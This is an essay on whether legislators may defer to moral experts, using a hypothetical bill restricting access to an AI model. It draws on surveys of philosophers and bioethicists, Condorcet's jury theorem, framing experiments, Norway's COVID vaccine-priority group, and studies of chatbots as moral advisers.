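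There is little sign that philosophers are persuading one another. Among those who had also answered a similar survey in 2009, the balance of opinion on most questions moved by less than two percentage points in eleven years. Individuals may have changed their minds in opposite directions, but if so, they were not converging. Bourget and Chalmers say it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth, and they don't offer their figures as a guide to what is true.

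### What bioethicists think

Bioethicists are closer to the kind of adviser the legislator would hire, since many help hospitals and governments make decisions. Pierson, Gibert and colleagues (2024) surveyed 824 bioethicists in the US for *Bioethicists Today*. According to *Survey*, Pierson's online summary, the researchers contacted 1,713 people who had spoken at the field's annual conference or belonged to a training programme, and 48% responded. That is about twice the response rate of the philosophers' survey.

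Nearly all the bioethicists thought that a doctor may not give life-saving care to an adult who understands the choice and refuses it, the point on which they agreed most. Large majorities also thought that abortion was permissible (87%) and that parents may select embryos to avoid a somewhat painful medical condition (82%). Only 22% would let parents select for traits such as eye colour, and only 15% would allow payment for organs. They were more divided about whether doctors may help patients end their own lives, which 59% accepted.

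In *Comparing the results of two surveys on the views of bioethicists*, Räsänen, Nissinen and Louhiala (2024) compare these figures with their own survey of 200 authors and editors from bioethics journals, some of them probably outside the US. Agreement was again strongest on refusing treatment, which 95% said patients should be allowed to do. More than 80% opposed the death penalty, thought the US should adopt universal healthcare and believed in a moral duty to be vaccinated. But respondents split almost evenly on whether children with gender dysphoria should be allowed puberty blockers. About 35% said yes, 34% said no, and the rest could not say or did not know enough about the issue.

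The wording of a question can affect how much agreement a survey finds. When Pierson and colleagues asked at which age it was most important to prevent a death, many bioethicists answered that all ages were equally important. Readers of the online summary found this absurd, since it seems to imply that an hour of one person's life matters as much as decades of another's. A member of the survey team replied that some people had probably found it hard to choose between a 1-year-old and a 25-year-old and picked "equally important" to mean "unsure".

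*Bioethicists' Perspectives on Ethical Research*, which covers other questions from the same survey, reports a finding close to the legislator's problem. The ethicists broadly opposed publishing instructions for making viruses that could cause a pandemic, so they mostly accept that some knowledge is too dangerous to share with everyone. But they were divided over whether researchers running trials in poor countries may give patients the local standard of care, which is often worse than what they would get in a rich country. The bill raises both kinds of question. It would restrict something dangerous, but an AI model has many more honest uses than instructions for making a virus, and many of the people who would lose those uses live in poorer countries.

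### What they think about AI

The 2020 survey of philosophers asked whether AI systems are conscious, which matters morally because many philosophers think that only conscious beings can be wronged. Only 3% thought that some AI systems of the time were conscious, and 82% rejected the idea. They were more divided about future systems, with 39% accepting that some would be conscious and 27% rejecting it. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) reports that philosophers of mind were more willing to accept it, with 50% in favor and 22% against. The near-agreement about "current" systems is now out of date, because the survey took place two years before ChatGPT came out.

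In early 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people, including philosophers, AI researchers and professional forecasters, for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). They asked whether it would be good to ban the creation of digital minds (computer systems with subjective experience) until 2040, which is something like a capability restriction. On a scale from 1 (definitely bad) to 7 (definitely good), the average answer was 5.1, and 8 of the 65 people who answered thought the ban would be bad.

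Their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Some of those who didn't call the ban bad were unsure, and Caviola and Saad had told everyone to ignore whether it could be enforced. Those in favour also gave different reasons. A ban would give people time to work out how to treat digital minds well, but it might also slow down AI in general, which some wanted for human safety. Supporters might therefore disagree about a ban that did only one of the two. The group also didn't agree on whether the lives of digital minds would be good or bad overall. Like the Delphi panel on AI risks, it probably included too many people who were already worried.

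### The jury theorem

Suppose a future survey found that most ethicists thought the bill unjust. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. If three judges answer a yes-or-no question, each might be right with probability 0.6 and make mistakes independently of the others. All three are then right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.432, because any of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right about 65% of the time, compared with 60% for any one judge.

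If an odd number n of judges are each right with probability p, the chance that exactly k of them are right is C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of n. Adding this up for every k above n/2 gives the chance that the majority is right.

| Number of judges | Each right 40% of the time | Each right 50% | Each right 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 40% | 50% | 60% |
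| **11** | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| **101** | 2% | 50% | 98% |

Condorcet's theorem, often cited as a reason to trust large groups, is just as strong a reason to distrust them if their members are wrong more often than not. If 101 judges are each right 40% of the time, their majority is almost always wrong.

The size of the majority doesn't show whether it is right, just as the three ethicists' rates of agreement didn't show whether they were mostly right or mostly wrong. Of the philosophers who took a side on abortion, 86% called it permissible. If they judged independently and were all equally reliable on this question, each had about an 86% chance of being right if abortion is permissible, and about a 14% chance if it isn't.

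It is plausible that years of careful thought don't make ethicists worse than chance at answering moral questions in general. This is less reassuring about any particular question, because everyone in a group may share the same blind spot. Aristotle thought about ethics as carefully as anyone and argued that some people are slaves by nature. If most philosophers of his time agreed, polling more of them would only have made the wrong answer look more certain.

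### Whether ethicists judge independently

The theorem also assumes that the judges reach their answers independently. Suppose eleven ethicists belong to three schools of thought, two with four members and one with three, and everyone in a school gives the same answer. Any two schools then make a majority. If each school is right 60% of the time and the schools are independent, the majority is right only 65% of the time, as with three judges. If all eleven repeat the answer of one teacher who is right 60% of the time, the majority is also right 60% of the time.

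The bioethicists' answers depend heavily on religion. In the survey by Räsänen and colleagues, 10% of atheists disagreed that abortion is permissible, compared with 60.5% of theists. For voluntary euthanasia the figures were 4% and 75%. So the majority in favour of each partly reflects how many atheists work in bioethics. A field of only theists like those who answered would probably have opposed both. To know which majority to trust, the legislator would need a view about religion, and bioethicists aren't experts on that.

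The AI ethicists she might consult also have professional reasons to favor the same conclusions. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, an essay on philosophers and the AI industry, describes the vast majority of work in AI ethics as negative. Following the philosopher Peter Königs, it attributes this partly to incentives that influence who advances in the field and what research gets done. If that is right, a hundred papers criticizing a technology are weaker evidence than they seem, because the philosophers may have written what journals would publish. Ethicists paid by AI companies have the opposite incentive, so the legislator could give extra weight to a conclusion that both groups accept.

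The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has a more general reason to doubt that people reach moral views on their own. He thinks we usually judge by intuition first and look for reasons later. He compares moral reasoning to a president's press secretary, who has to defend decisions without knowing how the president made them. In his view, our intuitions change mostly through contact with other people, sometimes because they give us reasons and sometimes just because our friends have taken a side.

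If this is true of ethics advisers, their judgements partly reflect who trained them and whom they talk to. The economists Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu found evidence of something similar among American judges, who hear some cases alongside colleagues assigned at random. Judges who sat with colleagues trained in economics began to hand down harsher sentences. A committee of eleven ethicists who have met every month for a year may therefore provide fewer than eleven independent judgements when it votes.

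One possible remedy is for advisers to discuss their views with a much wider range of people, including those whom a policy would affect. For the bill, this might mean a month of conversations with software firms in Jakarta, which would probably bring up considerations that the advisers had missed. But if advisers tend to adopt the views of the people they talk to, talking to new people could also make their judgements worse, and Haidt's theory gives no way to tell when this has happened. Haidt allows that a few people can reason their way to conclusions that go against their intuitions. Professional philosophers seem the most likely candidates, and psychologists have tested them.

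### Whether training makes philosophers more consistent

Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman looked for an error that researchers can detect without knowing the moral truth. People often judge turning the trolley more harshly if they have just thought about pushing a man off a footbridge. But the order of the two cases can't affect whether turning the trolley is right. So if order changes people's answers, some of those answers are mistaken, even if we don't know which.

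In 2012 Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave pairs of cases like these to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. The order of the cases affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's. It even affected which general principles the philosophers later endorsed, such as the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone deliberately is worse than causing the same harm as a foreseen side effect.

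In 2015 they also tested the effect of wording, using a famous problem in which a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme will certainly save 200 of them. The other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people prefer the first programme when they read that "200 people will be saved", but the second when they read that "400 people will die", although the outcomes are identical. Philosophers changed their answers about as much as other academics did. The effect was no smaller when the researchers made them pause and think about other ways of describing the case. Nor was it smaller among those who called themselves experts on the issue, or those who said they'd had a stable opinion before the experiment.

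These experiments covered only a few types of puzzle, and they don't show that most philosophers' moral judgements are wrong. But the wording of the legislator's question could have the same effect, because she could describe the bill by the deaths it would prevent or the deaths it would cause. To test for this, she could give half of her ethicists one description and half the other, with the same facts in both. If the two halves gave different verdicts, she would know that some ethicists were responding to the wording.

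### The case for trusting training

One reply, called the expertise defence, is that philosophers' training makes their intuitions more reliable than other people's. Rini, in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*, distinguishes two ways of supporting it. One is to name something that training improves, such as resistance to bias, though Rini admits that this improvement looks doubtful so far, citing the 2012 experiment among others. The other is to compare philosophers with universally accepted experts. The philosopher Timothy Williamson, for instance, says that nobody expects physicists to stop work and investigate their own skills because undergraduates are bad at laboratory experiments.

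Jesper Ryberg, another philosopher, objects that philosophers are not like mathematicians or chess players. A beginner who sees a difficult proof usually has no opinion about it, whereas almost anyone has an immediate opinion about the footbridge case. Ryberg takes this as a sign that philosophers' intuitions don't come from their special experience. Rini answers that ordinary people also have immediate opinions about how objects fall, what is causing their headache and whether a defendant is guilty, yet physicists, doctors and judges are still experts.

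Ryberg's second objection is that mathematicians have an independent check on their intuitions and moral philosophers don't. Rini replies, much as Irikefe did with eyesight, that requiring such a check would rule out too much. Judges, for example, check a ruling against other rulings, but there are still expert lawyers.

Her first reply is convincing, but the second works better for some professions than for others. People who know no medicine can count how many of a doctor's patients recover or die. Rini suggests in a footnote that such checks may not be fully independent, because what scientists count as an observation can depend on their theories. That may be a problem for some observations in physics, but it hardly affects a count of deaths. Law is more like ethics, but lawyers can check a ruling against authoritative statutes and precedents, and ethicists have no equivalent.

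Defenders can also point out that members of other professions, such as doctors, show bias, and that people don't take this as a reason to stop consulting them. In a 1982 experiment, Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked doctors, patients and students to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. More of them chose surgery when they read that 90 in 100 people survive the operation than when they read that 10 in 100 die. The doctors were as susceptible to this difference in wording as the patients.

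This is a fair point, but hospitals can limit the damage from framing effects. They can see which treatment keeps people alive and tell doctors to prescribe it however the figures are worded. Ethicists can remove a framing effect by looking at both descriptions, but they can't then check which answer was correct.

Training probably removes some errors that Schwitzgebel and Cushman didn't test for. An ethicist is less likely than a busy legislator to contradict himself or overlook a well-known objection to his view. The experiments also give the legislator no reason to prefer her own judgement, since people without training did no better. They weaken the case for treating an ethicist's first reaction to the bill as special evidence, but they don't affect the quality of his arguments.

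### Agreement on words

Governments, companies and professional bodies have published hundreds of documents on AI ethics, and these seem to agree closely. In 2019 Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena reviewed 84 of them in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*. No principle appeared in all 84, but 73 mentioned transparency, 68 justice or fairness, 60 the avoidance of harm, 60 responsibility and 47 privacy. Later reviews found similar agreement. Jessica Fjeld and colleagues identified eight common themes in 36 documents in 2020, and in 2023 Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues counted 17 principles in 200 documents, with transparency again the most common.

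These documents are even less independent of one another than ethicists are. The G20, for example, took its 2019 AI principles from those adopted a few weeks earlier by the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. In the 2019 review, African and South American countries were represented only through international organisations, so the people with most to lose from a capability restriction had little part in writing the principles.

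Jobin and her colleagues also found that the documents differed on what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to put them into practice. The bill's critic and its defender could both sign nearly all of these documents. The critic would cite fairness and the defender the avoidance of harm, and a list that contains both principles doesn't settle which should give way.

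Even one principle can conflict with itself. Suppose the government lets foreign firms apply for access to the restricted model and uses a screening tool to refuse firms likely to misuse the model. A thousand firms from each of two countries apply.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| **Firms that would misuse the model** | 200 | 50 |
| **Firms the tool refuses** | 320 | 80 |
| **Refused firms that would have misused it** | 160 | 40 |
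| **Harmless firms the tool refuses** | 160 of 800 (20%) | 40 of 950 (4%) |

In one sense the tool treats the countries equally. It catches 80% of the dangerous firms from each, and half of the firms it refuses from each are dangerous. But a harmless firm from country A is almost five times as likely to be refused as a harmless firm from country B. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that if two groups contain different shares of dangerous members, and a refusal is equally likely to be correct in both, any imperfect tool must either miss a larger share of one group's dangerous members or refuse a larger share of one group's harmless members. Two officials who had signed the same guideline requiring fairness could still disagree about whether to use the tool.

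## Whether policymakers may defer to moral experts

Suppose someone solves the problem of recognising moral experts, so the legislator knows that she is right about 60% of contested moral questions and that a certain ethicist is right about 80%. She thinks the bill is just, and he thinks it is unjust. If their mistakes are independent, he is right in about 73% of the cases where they disagree. A doctor with a similar record would easily persuade her to change her mind about a diagnosis. Many philosophers think she still shouldn't change her vote just because the ethicist says so, and some of their reasons concern her job more than his judgement.

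### Facts from experts, values from politicians

During the coronavirus pandemic, ministers in many countries had to decide whether to close schools. On the standard view of expertise in politics, epidemiologists could tell them how much closures would slow the virus, and psychologists could tell them how much closures would harm children, but the ministers had to weigh the infections against the harm. Facts alone never settle what a government ought to do, so experts who keep to the facts leave the decision to elected politicians.

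Governments often depart from the standard view. In 1974 Congress set up a commission to recommend ethical rules for research on human subjects, and the commission's Belmont Report of 1978 became very influential. When Yarden Niv and Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan surveyed philosophers in 2021, about a third said they had served as expert advisers on committees or similar bodies.

In 1988, Peter Singer defended policymakers' reliance on moral experts. He argued that leaders already take advice about what they ought to do, from voters and from advisers they appoint, and that nobody thinks this undemocratic. He saw no reason to exclude people who know more about ethics, as long as leaders remain free to reject their advice.

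Leaders sometimes reject expert advice. *Expert Authority and Objectivity* (Watson 2025) describes how Britain's vaccine committee recommended against giving the coronavirus vaccine to children aged 12 to 15 because it was uncertain about safety. Days later the government authorised the vaccine anyway, citing wider considerations such as mental health and missed school. The committee had considered only medical risks and benefits, so ministers could accept its medical assessment and still reject its recommendation. Rejecting advice responsibly is harder when leaders can't tell what is wrong with it.

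### When a politician cannot judge the argument

In 2023 the philosopher Jakob Elster argued that Singer's defence overlooks this problem. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A moral expert is more likely than a politician to answer a moral question correctly.
2. Some moral arguments are so complex that politicians can't tell whether they are sound.
3. A politician who receives such an argument must either defer to the expert or ignore the advice.
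4. Ignoring the advice makes a wrong decision more likely.
5. Deferring gives the expert more influence over the law than other citizens have, which conflicts with political equality.

Therefore, both choices have a moral cost.

A politician may be unable to follow a moral argument because moral philosophy has become technical. For example, John Rawls asked which principles of justice people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society, and philosophers now use decision theory to argue about the answer. Following arguments about gene therapy also requires some knowledge of genetics. A legislator who could master either subject in six months may have only an afternoon to spend on it. Advisers can write summaries, but a summary may convey the gist of an argument without enough detail to judge whether it works. An evaluation of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a respected British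 body, found that at least some of its intended readers considered its reports too difficult.

The claim about political equality depends on the difference between deference and persuasion, because an ethicist who persuades a legislator with good reasons also influences the law. The philosopher Niko Kolodny doesn't consider that undemocratic, since the ethicist's influence depends on the legislator's own judgement of his reasons. If she defers to him, his "vote no" counts for more than the same words from any of her constituents, however good their reasons are.

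Politicians often defer to engineers, and Elster has no objection. A parliament may rely on an engineer's estimate of how likely a bridge is to collapse, because people don't settle that kind of question by voting. But it must decide for itself how large a risk of collapse is worth taking to shorten people's journeys. The two questions are harder to separate in practice, because an estimate like the misuse adviser's 10% may already contain value judgements. Treating them differently still seems justified where we can separate them.

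According to Elster, the legislator can't avoid the dilemma by asking the ethicist only what follows from her own values, much as she might consult an engineer, because values rarely settle the answer. Norway's biotechnology act calls for respect for human dignity, human rights and personal integrity, and for avoiding discrimination on the basis of genetic background. Nobody can deduce from these principles whether to allow a particular prenatal test without deciding what dignity requires and what to do when it conflicts with another of them. People also revise their values when they see where those values lead, so an adviser who has to treat them as fixed can't reason properly.

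The bill illustrates Elster's point. Its critic and its defender both value fairness and safety, but they reach opposite conclusions. If the legislator asked just one of them what her values implied, his answer would depend on how he weighs those values, but it would be presented as if it followed from hers. A weak moral expert could still help by telling her that her values allow several answers and explaining what she would have to believe to prefer each one. She could then choose among them without deferring to anyone.

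### Reasons that citizens can understand

Elster's own solution starts from the idea that governments owe citizens understandable reasons for the laws they impose. The political theorist Cécile Laborde points out that people can at least argue with a reason they reject, but not with one they don't understand. Elster argues that if an argument is too complex for a politician to follow, many citizens probably can't follow it either, so she couldn't use it to justify a law to them. She may therefore leave it aside, and she doesn't need to defer to the person who made it.

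One objection is that this will lead to worse decisions. The political philosopher Jeffrey Howard says that if the moral truth about a policy is complicated, that "is simply our fate". Elster answers that in a democracy, a policy that nobody can justify to the citizens can't be the best policy, so politicians lose nothing by rejecting it.

This answer removes the drawback mostly by definition. Suppose a sound but very difficult argument shows that the bill wrongs the foreign researchers it shuts out. Their loss is just as great even if American voters can't follow the argument. It would be more plausible to admit that the requirement sometimes leads to unjust laws and say that legitimacy justifies accepting them. How much injustice that involves would then depend on how often the difficult arguments are right and how much harm the simpler ones do.

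The requirement also allows some kinds of deference. The legislator could tell her constituents, "He is right about these questions more often than I am," which is a reason anyone can understand. Elster considers a similar suggestion from the philosopher Sean Donahue and replies that the public would have to trust the ethicist, and that this trust depends on a track record, which is hard to establish in ethics. That is true in practice, but it means that Elster's solution depends partly on the lack of a way to check moral judgement. If voters could look up an ethicist's record as easily as a weather forecaster's, the requirement alone wouldn't rule out deference.

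An argument can also be easy to follow but very hard to judge. Anyone can understand the claim that a government which blocks a sale harms the buyer, and the reply that it merely fails to help. Citizens could argue about both. But the legislator may understand both and still have no idea which is right, and she will be just as tempted to defer as if the argument had been full of decision theory. Elster's solution does little to help her here, and most of the dispute over the bill seems to be like this.

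### The risk of wronging other people

David Enoch thinks philosophers worry too much about the person who defers and not enough about the people her decision affects. In *Moral Deference*, he argues that we have a duty to minimise our risk of doing wrong, at least when everything else is equal. So if someone else is more likely to judge correctly, deferring to them can be morally required, and even admirable. By the figures above, the legislator would vote wrongly on 40 of every 100 contested questions if she followed her own judgement and on 20 if she followed the ethicist's. Enoch would ask why other people should suffer from 20 extra mistakes so that she can make up her own mind.

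He still has to explain why deference seems strange. He answers that we want people to respond emotionally to the particular things that make acts right or wrong. We want someone to be moved by an animal's pain, and not merely by a wish to avoid whatever is wrong. A person who defers may have that wish without being moved by the pain. Robert Howell draws a similar distinction in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, whose title refers to an imaginary service that gives people the correct answers to their moral questions. Howell allows that deferring might almost always be right when working out the answer oneself would be too burdensome, but he thinks it would still have been better to reach the answer without deferring.

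Enoch's argument seems stronger for a legislator than for a private person, because her mistakes harm many more people. But in his main example, one person casts the deciding vote on whether to fund a war, whereas in a legislature many members may defer at once. By Condorcet's theorem, a majority of 101 independent legislators who are each right 60% of the time is right about 98% of the time. If they all defer to the same ethicist, who is right 80% of the time, each legislator's vote becomes more reliable, but the majority is right only 80% of the time.

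Real legislators vote with their parties, so their mistakes are far from independent. A legislature of three independent blocs would be right only about 65% of the time, like the three schools of ethicists, and would do better to follow the ethicist. So even if only correct decisions mattered, whether a legislator should defer would depend partly on what her colleagues did.

### What a legislator loses by deferring

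Hills objects to deference because of its effect on a person's understanding, which she connects to the moral worth of actions. Kant compared a shopkeeper who gives the right change out of duty with one who does it out of self-interest. Hills adds a third who does it only because somebody told him it was right. He may mean well, but he doesn't act on the reasons that make the action right, so Hills thinks his action lacks moral worth.

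Moral worth matters less in politics. A clinic in Malaysia that keeps its access to the model benefits just as much whether or not the legislator's vote had moral worth. Hills compares moral judgement to drinking. A temperate person would have one glass of wine, but some people who try to copy her will not stop at one. Similarly, people with good reason to distrust their own moral judgement may do better to follow a wiser person's judgement than to try to judge as that person does.

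Understanding the moral reasons for a vote is still useful to a legislator because she has to answer to other people. If she votes against the bill, a constituent may ask why, perhaps because hackers once shut down the hospital where his daughter works. If she can only say that an ethicist told her the bill was unjust, he has no reasons to dispute. When she understands the reasons and can explain them, he can tell her what she has missed, and she can change her mind before the next vote.

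Archard objects to treating moral philosophers as experts partly because he thinks that even a fully developed moral theory ultimately rests on common-sense morality, the basic rules that ordinary people already know and live by. Philosophers may be the only ones who can develop a complete set of moral judgements from these rules, which gives them a limited expertise. But he argues from the values of autonomy and democracy that philosophers should not want other people to defer to them.

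The argument from common sense seems weaker than the argument from democracy. A grammarian's theory of English also rests on what ordinary speakers say, but the grammarian may know better than they do which rule explains an unusual sentence. Similarly, a philosopher could see that two widely accepted rules conflict when applied to the bill. But the philosopher might not be able to say which rule should give way, since common sense may contain no answer.

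### Handing over the decision

The legislator could also vote to let a panel that includes ethicists decide who may use the model. Some philosophers think this escapes the usual objections to deference, because someone who delegates a question can still understand the answer or disagree with it. Legislators also can't be expected to understand each of the thousands of decisions they delegate, from drug approvals to aircraft inspections. If they may delegate those to panels of scientists, it seems they may delegate moral questions to panels that include moral experts.

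This answers Hills fairly well, but the worry about political equality remains. A panel that makes binding decisions has more influence than an adviser the legislator can ignore. Defenders can reply that elected politicians create the panel, limit its powers and can abolish it. How much that helps depends on what they delegate. Congress could tell a panel to block any model that creates more than a 5% chance of a serious attack. Congress would then have settled how much risk to accept, and the panel would mostly have to estimate the risk. If Congress instead told the panel to block models whose risk is "unacceptable", the panel would have to decide how much risk to accept.

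McGrath's two meanings of "authority" help explain what such panels do. Experts have content authority because they know more, while bodies that get to decide have governance authority. People may have good reason to follow such a body's decisions even if they aren't sure it knows better, because somebody has to coordinate them. Hospital ethics committees apply rules much as university exam boards do, and their power comes from those rules. The law behind Britain's committee on animal experiments required it to include doctors or vets and at least one lawyer. It didn't require a philosopher, although one usually served.

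On this account, government ethics bodies have governance authority but no content authority over what is right. This fits how governments treat them, since ministers expect reasons and often ignore the conclusions. Pykett and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics policy advisory ecosystems enhancing operative, discursive and adaptive capacities*, distinguish "ethics advice", which draws on skill in ethics, from "ethical advice", which would tell a government the one morally good thing to do. But a busy minister who reads only the recommendations and signs them blurs this distinction by treating the body as if it had content authority.

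In *Philosophers as Technocrats?*, Niv argues that even if philosophers have only a modest kind of expertise, governments have a duty to consult them on many decisions. A state should consider its options thoroughly to avoid harming citizens needlessly, and philosophers can help it do so, much as lawyers and economists can. This seems a good argument for consulting philosophers, though it gives little guidance on how far to follow their advice.

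Holst (2023), in *Worries About Philosopher Experts*, cautiously favours involving philosophers but thinks they could take political questions out of politics. Economists and engineers sometimes do this without anyone noticing, by presenting a choice between values as a technical matter. Ethicists do it more openly, by offering a "right" answer to a question about which citizens reasonably disagree. Holst thinks this openness is an advantage because people can see the value judgement and criticise it.

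She also worries that governments will use ethicists strategically, and that ethicists will please governments to get more work. The bill would make this easy. A president who wanted to restrict the model could appoint the defender, one who didn't could appoint the critic, and each could truthfully claim to have consulted a well-qualified philosopher. Holst would not give such a task to a single professor. She recommends mixed committees, checks by specialists in other fields, and published background documents. These measures would make the advice harder to rig, but whoever chose the committee's members would still have a lot of influence over its answer.

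### Norway's vaccine-priority group

A commission that had to make urgent and very unwelcome choices can help test these arguments. In autumn 2020, Norway expected its first supplies of coronavirus vaccine to fall far short of demand. Its public health institute asked six academics from medicine, philosophy and political science to recommend goals for the vaccination programme and say in general terms who should go first. *Priority setting of COVID-19 vaccines in Norway* (Feiring and Solberg, 2021) is an insider's account, since Feiring was one of the six and Solberg worked in the group's secretariat.

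The group met six times. According to the Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *Advice on priority groups for coronavirus vaccination in Norway (Ethics report)* (2020), it began with five values (equal respect, welfare, equity, trust and legitimacy) and then ranked five goals, with preventing deaths first and reopening society last. The group recommended vaccinating people at high risk of severe illness first and healthcare workers second, but reversing that order if infection became widespread. The institute then made its own recommendations to the government, which made the final decision, as the institute's *Coronavirus vaccination* explains. Feiring and Solberg write that the health authorities largely adopted the group's main advice.

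This process matches Singer's model and departs from the standard view, because six unelected academics ranked preventing deaths above protecting jobs. The economist Steinar Holden publicly objected that vaccination should aim to reduce all the harm from the pandemic, including harm from the restrictions. He could object to the ranking because the group had published it, which supports Holst's point about openness. We can't tell from the outcome whether the authorities deferred to the group, because they may have read its reasons and found them convincing.

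The computer modelling was the hardest part for the public to follow. It suggested that vaccines did the most good in regions where transmission was particularly low or particularly high. Feiring and Solberg say that growing reliance on such models makes the debate less transparent. The moral arguments were not especially complex, so in this case at least, Elster's worry about complexity applies better to the facts than to the ethics.

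His point about values has more support. The group disagreed about whether to save as many lives or as many years of life as possible, and welfare, one of its five values, is compatible with both. It settled on saving the most lives because the choice would make little difference to who got priority. To see why, suppose, using invented figures, that a country can prevent 10,000 infections in one age group, and that preventing a death gives an 80-year-old another 10 years and a 30-year-old another 50.

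| Who gets the vaccine | Share of infected people who would die | Deaths prevented | Years of life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| **80-year-olds** | 1 in 20 | 500 | 5,000 |
| **30-year-olds** | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 50 |
| **30-year-olds, with a different virus** | 1 in 50 | 200 | 10,000 |

Both measures gave priority to the old in the case of the coronavirus, so the members could agree on a policy without settling their disagreement. If the virus had killed one in fifty of the young, they would have had to settle it or vote. It is encouraging that the group could still give useful advice, but its agreement about the policy was no evidence that anyone had the right view about the value of a life.

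The group also considered whether healthcare workers deserved early vaccination in return for the risks they had taken. Norway's official criteria for health spending give no weight to this argument, and the group relied instead on the benefits of protecting patients and keeping hospitals running. *Prioritizing health care workers and first responders for access to the COVID19* (Thorsteinsdottir and Madsen, 2021) holds that healthcare workers' right to a safe workplace should count too. It notes that the Nordic countries differed over how much priority to give these workers. So even ethicists who claim only to apply a country's values may reach different answers depending on which statement of those values they use.

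Members of the group didn't claim the authority to settle everything. The Local reported that one of them, Reidun Førde, said an ethics group couldn't "start fine tuning these difficult judgements" between types of patient and that the health authorities had to decide. The legislator could copy much of this arrangement. But the Norwegians who had to wait for a vaccine could vote against the government that made them wait, and most could expect to get one eventually. Many of those who would lose access to the model live abroad and have no vote. Elster's objection to deference protects the treatment of American citizens as equals, which would do nothing for people abroad.

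### AI systems as moral advisers

A legislator can now get moral advice from a chatbot within minutes, without convening a commission. Chatbots already do some of what Howell's imaginary service does but, unlike with that service, nobody knows how often their moral answers are right.

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Danica Dillion and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, his *New York Times* advice column. About 900 Americans rated the advice and, on average, thought GPT-4o's was slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

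The study measured perceived expertise. Its correctness ratings show what the raters believed, and the researchers had no list of right answers to compare them with, which they would have needed to calibrate the model. The ratings would be indirect evidence of the model's accuracy if the raters were good at recognising correct moral advice, but that assumption is unproven, as it is when a client picks the adviser she agrees with. People can trust a fraud who is wrong, and Watson uses the myth of Cassandra, whose true prophecies nobody believed, to show that an expert can also be right without being trusted.

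Developers often train chatbots by having people compare answers and then adjusting the model to produce more of the kind people prefer, which is another reason to expect chatbots to get high ratings. Similarly, if a company develops a cake by testing it on tasting panels, we should expect another panel to like it, but the panel's approval is very weak evidence that the cake is good for anyone.

Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov go further in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025). They consider three current ways of aligning AI systems with human values: crowdsourcing, in which developers collect many people's moral judgements for a model to match; training on people's ratings of answers; and "constitutional" training, in which a model revises its answers to fit a list of written principles. They argue that none of these gives people a good epistemic reason to accept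 a system's answer to a controversial moral question, meaning a reason to think the answer is correct. They also argue that none provides a good political reason, such as that the answer came from a process with the right to settle the matter.

The epistemic half of this argument follows from the difficulties with human experts, because there is no independent check on whether the people who rate chatbots have good moral judgement. Written principles have the same problem as Norway's biotechnology act, because a model still needs some way to weigh the principles against each other when it answers a question about the bill.

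The political half seems easier to fix. A company could adopt principles written by an elected parliament instead of its own staff, which would give citizens more reason to accept the results as legitimate but no more reason to think them correct. Many human ethicists also lack both kinds of support, so the argument gives the legislator no reason to defer to them instead.

AI advice does differ from an ethicist's in scale. If half of Congress consulted the same chatbot, one company's training decisions could influence hundreds of votes, and the legislators would lose much of the benefit of making independent mistakes. The company might also have a stake in the answer. The bill would restrict the model to large companies with good security, so a legislator who asked a large developer's chatbot whether this was fair would be consulting the product of a firm that stood to gain. She could ask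 several chatbots for the best arguments on each side and judge them herself, but if the chatbots all came from companies that would keep their access, they might all leave out the same objection.

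## Deciding without a calibrated moral authority

A legislator who won't defer to an ethicist or a chatbot still has to vote on the bill. She could try to work out which moral view is most likely to be true, or she could look for a rule that people with different views can accept. These two aims can lead to different votes, because half the country may reject the view most likely to be true.

Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, explains why it is hard to choose between these aims. If Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, there is a fact about who is right, and their opinions are evidence about it. If Carla wants to go skiing and Dan wants to go snorkelling, there is no such fact, and they need a fair compromise. Moral disagreement could call for either treatment. An epistemic solution aims at the moral truth and uses people's opinions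 as evidence of it. A political solution aims at a fair compromise and uses their opinions more like votes. (The word "political" comes from an earlier conference poster, Robinson's *Moral Disagreement and Artificial Intelligence*. Her later paper says "compromise".)

Robinson also considers applying a moral theory, such as utilitarianism, but people disagree about which theory is true, and the principles they share rarely settle everything. She was writing about AI systems that make decisions for people who disagree, but legislators face much the same problem.

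### Advisers who draw maps

Whichever aim she chooses, the legislator needs to know the main moral views and what each would commit her to. A weak moral expert can tell her this. According to Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, weak moral experts can give people valid moral arguments that start from views that might be true, but only strong moral experts can give them sound ones. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if its premises are also true.

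On this model, philosophers work out what each view implies, including anything surprising or unwelcome, and explain it in plain language. Each member of the public then compares each view and its implications with her own values and her judgements about particular cases. Two people can hear the same explanation and choose different views. The political theorist Avner de Shalit proposes nearly the reverse, with philosophers collecting the public's opinions and doing the weighing themselves. Mintz-Woo objects that a philosopher could then discard whatever the public said.

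For the bill, part of such a map might look like this:

| A view she might hold | What it implies about the bill | What else she would have to accept |
|---|---|---|
| **Only the number of lives matters** | Support it if it saves more lives than it costs | Poor countries may lose useful tools whenever the total comes out slightly ahead |
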